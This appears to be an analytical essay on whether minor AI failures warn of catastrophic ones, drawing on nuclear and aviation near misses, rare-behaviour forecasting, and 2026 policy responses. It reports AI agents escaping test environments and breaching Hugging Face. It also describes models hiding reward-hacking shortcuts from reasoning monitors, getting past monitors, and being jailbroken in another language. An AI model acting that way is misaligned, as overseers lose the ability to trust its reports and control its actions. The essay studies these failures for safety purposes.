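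The value of such a chain depends on whether people catch the failures along the way. Suppose ten generations of models separate today's models from a superintelligence, and each has a 5 percent chance of turning out dangerously misaligned. If nobody catches any of these failures, the chance of getting through all ten generations safely is about 60 percent. If people catch and repair four out of five, it rises to about 90 percent. But a model that helps check its successor may miss a flaw they share. Bensinger adds that a model too weak to notice the conflict between its own aims and ours is probably also too weak to do the research properly.

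Clara Collier makes the same point against the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and plans its escape. She asks why lessons from existing models would not help to contain Sable if it is only doing more intensely what they already do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies hold their models back with clever tricks, which fail once an AI's capabilities are deep enough. Collier replies that calling safeguards shallow and capabilities deep is just a choice of words.

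The book supports its case better with an example, which one of its defenders quoted to Collier, than with its adjectives. From late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get round the training more easily by asking in Portuguese. The training had not fully carried over from one language to another, let alone to a much more capable system. Collier answers that many other safeguards have worked, so such cases are a reason for great care rather than proof that every attempt will fail. On the evidence so far she is right, although the safeguards that worked also did so in the period the book calls Before, when AI is not yet powerful enough to resist human control.

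Another participant in that exchange described how a safeguard might fail without a large increase in ability. In the example, an overseer with no sense of humour reads everything an earnest model writes. As the model gradually learns sarcasm, the overseer can still read every word but no longer understands what the model means.

Max Harms, who started the exchange with *Contra Collier on IABIED*, argues that earlier work can be useful even if people get only one try. If astronomers discovered a deadly asteroid with time for only one launch, everything engineers know about spacecraft would be useful, but they would still have only one attempt. Bensinger's position that present work on alignment is relevant but insufficient should be read in this sense. That position is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement a matter of degree, and the asteroid example doesn't show how much of the necessary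 knowledge people could gain in advance.

The line between Before and After can move, because whether an AI could take over depends on the world as well as on the AI, as Collier points out. Bensinger's ruler could enlarge the palace guard, and people could likewise secure their networks and watch for new pathogens. Such precautions might stop an AI that could have taken over an unprepared world. The line can also move the other way. If companies put an existing model in charge of more and more computers, it could become able to take over without further training, and its old test results would date from before it had that ability.

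### Near misses in other industries

Safety engineers have tried for nearly a century to learn about rare disasters from common mishaps. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing small accidents would make big ones proportionally rarer.

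If AI accidents followed this pattern, hundreds of smaller ones would come before every catastrophe, and nobody would need to fear a sudden one. But the triangle has serious weaknesses. The safety consultant Fred Manuele and other critics point out that nobody has been able to find the records behind Heinrich's figures. They also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so a factory can prevent many cut fingers and still be just as likely to explode.

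This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. A panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. In the years before the explosion, there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack. These were better warnings than injuries such as sprained ankles because they were small versions of the disaster.

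Most entries in the AI Incident Database resemble the sprained ankles. For example, a fall in deepfake fraud would reveal little about whether agents might one day act together against their operators. Incidents in which agents escape from a test environment and hide what they are doing are more like the vapour releases, even when they harm nobody.

Nuclear regulators look for this second kind of event. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to study accident precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. If two safeguards remained, with independent chances of failure of 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, the chance of damage was 1 in 10,000. The commission counts an event as a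 precursor if the chance of damage was above 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was above 1 in 1,000. This lets the commission estimate the risk of an accident even in years without one.

An event from before the programme shows how much people can learn from a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor was running at only about a tenth of full power, and its core was undamaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach other plants in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where a reactor by the same designer was running at nearly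 full power. Operators made much the same mistake, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

A tenth of the power produced no meltdown at all, rather than a proportionally smaller one, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Yet the small failure was an almost perfect guide to the large one, because both had the same cause.

AI developers can't yet copy the commission's calculation, because they have no model that gives the chance of each safeguard failing. It's also doubtful that the safeguards would fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled several backup generators at once, and a misaligned AI might actively search for one way past every safeguard. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail.

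Near misses can mislead as well. On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but no shuttle was lost, and managers came to accept the damage as normal. The evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather made the damage worse. The commission that investigated the accident found that the group had looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Counting all flights, damage had occurred on 3 of 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all 4 at 63°F (17°C) or below. The link to temperature was clear only when the flights without damage were included. Even the full record could only hint at what would happen on *Challenger*, whose seals were expected to be more than 20 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any earlier flight.

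### Forecasting rare behaviour

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear regulators because they can create near misses on purpose. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, developers can measure the small chance that it complies.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a bad response, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At a billion questions a day, that rate would still allow three million failures daily.

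Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each question. Instead of recording whether a model misbehaves, they estimate the probability that a given question will make it do so. Most of this risk usually comes from a few questions with unusually high probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. They found that it follows a regular pattern,

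−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−b)

where c and b are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten riskiest questions in a small sample and extend the line to a larger one. The table shows an invented case in which the logarithm halves whenever the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
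| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, while the public, asking a million, would find one that triggered a failure about a third of the time. The failure would seem to appear without warning, but someone who had measured how likely failures were could have predicted it.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. An underestimate makes a system seem safer than it is. Across all sample sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

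They also tested whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere when given different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the small sample had made the model prefer the harmful option. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it is running a company's computers.

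The method predicts what happens when people ask one model more questions of the same kind. The largest increase tested was about a thousandfold, and the questions always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers adapt and that people will use models in new ways. Moving to a more capable model is a bigger change than either, because the new model may have quite different probabilities of failure.

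*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a harder task that is closer to what people need to know. It gives 17 models further training on narrow sets of bad examples, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The forecaster learns from the 12 weaker models and must predict how the 5 strongest will behave after training on data the forecaster has not seen. One simple rule it must beat is a majority vote, which predicts that a strong model will misbehave if most of the weaker ones did after the same training. Success would show that some failures carry over predictably from weak models to stronger ones. But the 5 strongest include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which could not have defeated humanity, so the task does not test whether forecasts hold across the line between Before and After.

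### A repair that hides the fault

Developers who find a failure usually want to train it away, but the training can remove the evidence of the failure without fixing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies check that reasoning for bad intentions, mostly using other AIs. Google looked for this loss of evidence in a training run that acted directly on the written reasoning.

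*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that did not contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

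Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen open talk of shortcuts fall by three-fifths and concluded that the training was working. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of those 126 were silent, compared with 11 of the original 100, so the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

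Google also did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in the other run. In that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained somewhat useful. One small run can't show how quickly the same drop would happen in a large one.

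Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors for this reason. Mowshowitz thinks approaches like Google's have not meaningfully weakened this kind of monitoring so far, but that it is getting harder for other reasons, which may include indirect pressure from training. He reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance helps monitoring for now, because the tasks where people would most want to read a model's reasoning are also those where the model gains most from reasoning freely. The drop may shrink as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

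### When is a failure informative?

Davis-Besse was informative because Three Mile Island had the same weakness. Experiments can test whether a minor AI failure and a serious one share a cause. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Training on tasks without any oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23 to 50 percent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

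Heinrich's triangle would fit these models better than it fitted the refinery, because whatever the models learned from petty cheating also made serious cheating more likely. The tasks were artificial and similar, which makes it easier for a habit to spread between them. The result is still a good reason to take petty cheating seriously in a model that will later have more power.

Developers also need to trace the failure to a cause they can look for in other models. A phrase that makes one model misbehave may have no effect on the next, but training that rewards cheating will probably affect both similarly, even if nobody can yet explain what happens inside them. Developers can test a suspected cause by training several models with and without it, which NASA could hardly have done with spacecraft and crews.

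The failure must also come from a system that has not adapted to the test. A relief valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may behave better because it recognises a test, or may have learned in training not to mention what it is doing, as in Google's run. Developers can guard against the second problem by keeping some monitors entirely out of training and comparing their results with those of the monitors that influenced it. If the monitors that influenced training show a large improvement and the others show none, the model has probably learned to satisfy the monitors it was trained with. This helps less with the first problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave well for any monitor.

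A repair also needs checking on the next system, and companies do not always manage this, even with simple faults in their own procedures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a series of mistakes that exposed models' written reasoning to the training signal. A miscommunication caused the exposure in Claude Opus 4. A technical error then affected a small part of the training of Opus 4.6. Another error, which went unnoticed for a long time, affected about 8 percent of the reasoning in Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research argues that after finding the smaller error, Anthropic should have changed its process so that no such exposure could happen again. The exposures had different causes, so repairing one fault did not prevent the others.

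Repeated checks can build some confidence in a repair. Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely a run of successes is to continue. If a repair has held on nine successive models, the rule gives a 10 in 11 chance that it will hold on the next. But that estimate applies only if the next model is of the same kind as the first nine. If the tenth model is the first that could defeat humanity, the repair has never been tested on a model with that ability, and the true chance could be much lower.

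## Do early failures prompt governments and companies to act?

Understanding a failure does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know how significant the message board was, and the company restarted its tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the testing.

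People can also respond forcefully to a failure they have misunderstood. Whether small AI disasters would help prevent a large one therefore depends on managers and politicians as well as engineers.

### Alarms that come too early

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares named the Lemoine effect after him. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the first alarm about AI always comes from the most easily alarmed person, before the technology justifies it. In their account, others rightly dismiss the alarm, and by the time AI improves enough to make the worry reasonable, people have already learned to ignore it.

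Yudkowsky and Soares think Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but they are troubled that companies responded by discouraging their models from claiming to be conscious. Anthropic, for example, instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question. This makes it even harder to raise the alarm again, because a model that follows such instructions gives people little evidence about whether it is conscious.

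They expect the same to happen with deception and escape attempts. In August 2025 they wrote that the world had met the early signs with "a collective shrug". That was a little harsh even then, since 28 governments had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit in 2023. In September 2025 California also passed a law requiring large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. But neither the declaration nor the law stopped anyone from building more capable AI.

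Resignations from AI companies offer a rough test of the Lemoine effect, because several researchers have given much the same warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views their posts received. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Jacob Coxon's post when he left Anthropic that September passed 100 million views within days.

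The Lemoine effect would predict the fall from Leike to Sharma, but Coxon's post shows that people can start listening again. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, and senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right.

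### Two precedents

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a disaster would produce a sensible response. Their main precedent is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. After COVID, experts could not agree on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In August 2025 the riskiest experiments were still largely unrestricted around the world, though one might have expected governments to ban them just in case.

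The longer history is more encouraging. In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but the accidents prompted the White House to act within months. That October it paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two other viruses, and the pause lasted until December 2017. The pandemic killed millions but took years to prompt a similar response. President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. Still, both measures covered only American public money, and the first was temporary.

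The other precedent is the invasion of Iraq. The United States responded to the attacks of September 11 partly by overthrowing a largely unrelated government, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if they had prepared.

But the example also shows that people may have the wrong policy ready. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter one would have seen through the trick.

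### When does a warning work?

People who study warning shots have proposed eight conditions for one to lead to useful action. The table applies them to the July 2026 break-in.

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| It happens | Yes |
| People still have time to respond | Probably |
| It makes a strong impression | Partly, since nobody was hurt and no public service failed |
| It happens quickly | Yes, though the news came out over six weeks |
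| It surprises people | It surprised some |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes, because OpenAI confirmed it |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly |
| A workable policy is ready | Partly, since there were proposals but few laws |

The break-in's greatest strength as a warning was that it could clearly be attributed to AI. Attack Surface AI uses the term "clean warning shots" for events in which AI is unambiguously at the centre. An engineered pandemic that killed millions might not qualify, because investigators might never learn whether AI had helped to make the virus.

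An event has to surprise the public to change public opinion, but a policy will be ready only if somebody expected the event. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack on his company "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes it as odd that anyone was surprised. In an earlier breach of a Mexican water utility, Claude had picked out the systems that control physical equipment as a target, although the human attackers had not set out to reach them.

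A single event is unlikely to meet all eight conditions. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, an event would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time. With ten such events, the chance that at least one met them all would be 84 percent. That figure is probably too high, because repeated incidents become less surprising. But not every condition is essential, since the break-in had real consequences without meeting all of them.

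### The responses of 2026

| Response | Did a failure cause it? | What does it address? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training and adds safeguards | Yes, the break-in | Mostly similar incidents |
| California sues OpenAI | Yes, the break-in | Similar incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, poor results in safety tests | That model's behaviour |
| Anthropic delays training | No specific one, says its chief executive | More capable future AI |
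| The US and China set up an incident channel | Unclear | Incidents of any kind |
| The public grows more worried | Partly | Both present harms and extinction |

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also isolated its test environments better and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff must now stop any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

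OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. The new measures should make a repeat less likely, but they would be less effective against an AI that could plan without writing its reasoning down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable ones that outsiders could verify.

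California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants the court to make the company introduce monitoring and secure test environments and pay $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Even if each of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted as a violation, the penalty would be only $44 million. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from risky practices. That could cost the company far more than the penalty.

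In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames the attack on a company that put growth ahead of safety, not on "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems", and says it was entirely foreseeable. This may be a sensible legal argument, but it treats the break-in as ordinary corporate negligence that better management could fix. It leaves open whether anyone could control a much more capable AI. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. If so, a judgment against one company would fix only part of it.

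OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a failure found before release. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The break-in may have contributed, since OpenAI had tightened those standards in response to it. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of a failure that has harmed nobody. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

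Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The break-in may still have influenced him, since he cited it in a September essay calling for a slower pace, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* shows that the company was already proposing a global way to slow AI down in June, before the break-in.

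The delay is more forward-looking than California's lawsuit, but its estimated effect is small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 6 percent of the delay's length, probably because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft.

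Governments have done less to slow AI down. Alberto reports that Trump and Xi Jinping rejected Amodei's September proposal. That month the United States did announce a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in led to them. Such a channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would not stop either from building one. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

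Public concern is now widespread. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The break-in can't explain all of this concern. The writer Jasmine Sun says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people were still more worried about data centres in mid-August, and that their anger later merged with fear of misaligned agents.

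The world's response in 2026 was therefore substantial. But Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that people would respond to a disaster caused by a weaker AI without doing much about superintelligence, and that prediction has held up better. The measures that clearly followed from the break-in mostly aim to prevent another one. Proposals to slow AI development in general have been based at least as much on the speed of progress as on the break-in, and some were made before it happened.

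### Policies for different kinds of harm

If harm could jump without notice, waiting for a clear warning would be reckless. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in fog. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt before any threshold is visible. If harm would in fact have grown gradually, a halt would delay medical and economic progress by years, and might give governments intrusive powers over computing that they didn't need.

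About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of everyone now alive. Even if advanced AI could prevent every one of those deaths, at most that many people would die because of a one-year halt in developing it. Counting only lives, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. But it won't reduce the danger if developers resume a year later knowing no more than before.

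The economic cost of a pause may also be smaller than it sounds. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could support years of growth even if development stopped today, and discusses an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause together for a couple of years. A halt by the United States alone would be riskier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. A complete halt could erase the American lead in about a year, although ChinaTalk concludes that a partial slowdown would not necessarily do so.

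Rules based on measured capability would allow development to continue up to a set level. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or release of models above certain levels unless safety has improved to match. Such rules work if danger rises with something people can measure and the limit leaves enough room for error.

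That margin may have to be very large. Suppose developers know the task length at which an AI would become dangerous. They test every three months and need six more months to agree on a response and carry it out. AI could then improve for nine months after the last reassuring test. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, its time horizon would grow 5.7-fold. If the test could also underestimate the horizon by a factor of 2.3, development would have to stop at about 8 percent of the dangerous level. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, the figure would be 18 percent. A cautious rule might therefore have to apply when an AI's time horizon is less than a tenth of the dangerous level, which many people would think absurdly early.

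Nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous, and experts disagree about how to set limits. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally wanted limits that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and worried that companies would understate risks to stay below them. They agreed that a company should disclose when a model exceeds a limit, but not on what else it should do. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easy to compare over time, but it doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has gained.

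Such a rule creates false confidence if the limit is too high or a model hides its abilities. If the limit is too low, companies lose time over harmless models. This is a serious possibility, given Naam's evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate performance in real work. Testing can also be dangerous, since the break-in began during a test of hacking ability.

The third approach is to learn from incidents and make society more resilient. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they argue that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also compare AI safety to seat belts and better roads, which made cars safer without stopping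 people from driving.

The comparison with cars also shows how many people can die under this approach. By the time Congress passed a national law on vehicle safety in 1966, well over a million Americans had died on the roads. The country could survive those losses and learn from them. If an AI could kill everyone, no one would be left to learn from the failure, so resilience would help only if it stopped the first attempt.

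Learning from incidents also requires companies to report them. The Next Web warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in. Closing this gap would take few resources and would help whichever view of harm is right. Isolating test environments better would also help in either case.

Someone can believe in gradual progress without accepting the third approach. Paul Christiano, who argued for years that AI would improve without a sudden jump, now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano is right, governments may have less time to respond to a gradual change than the United States took to restrict virus research after COVID.
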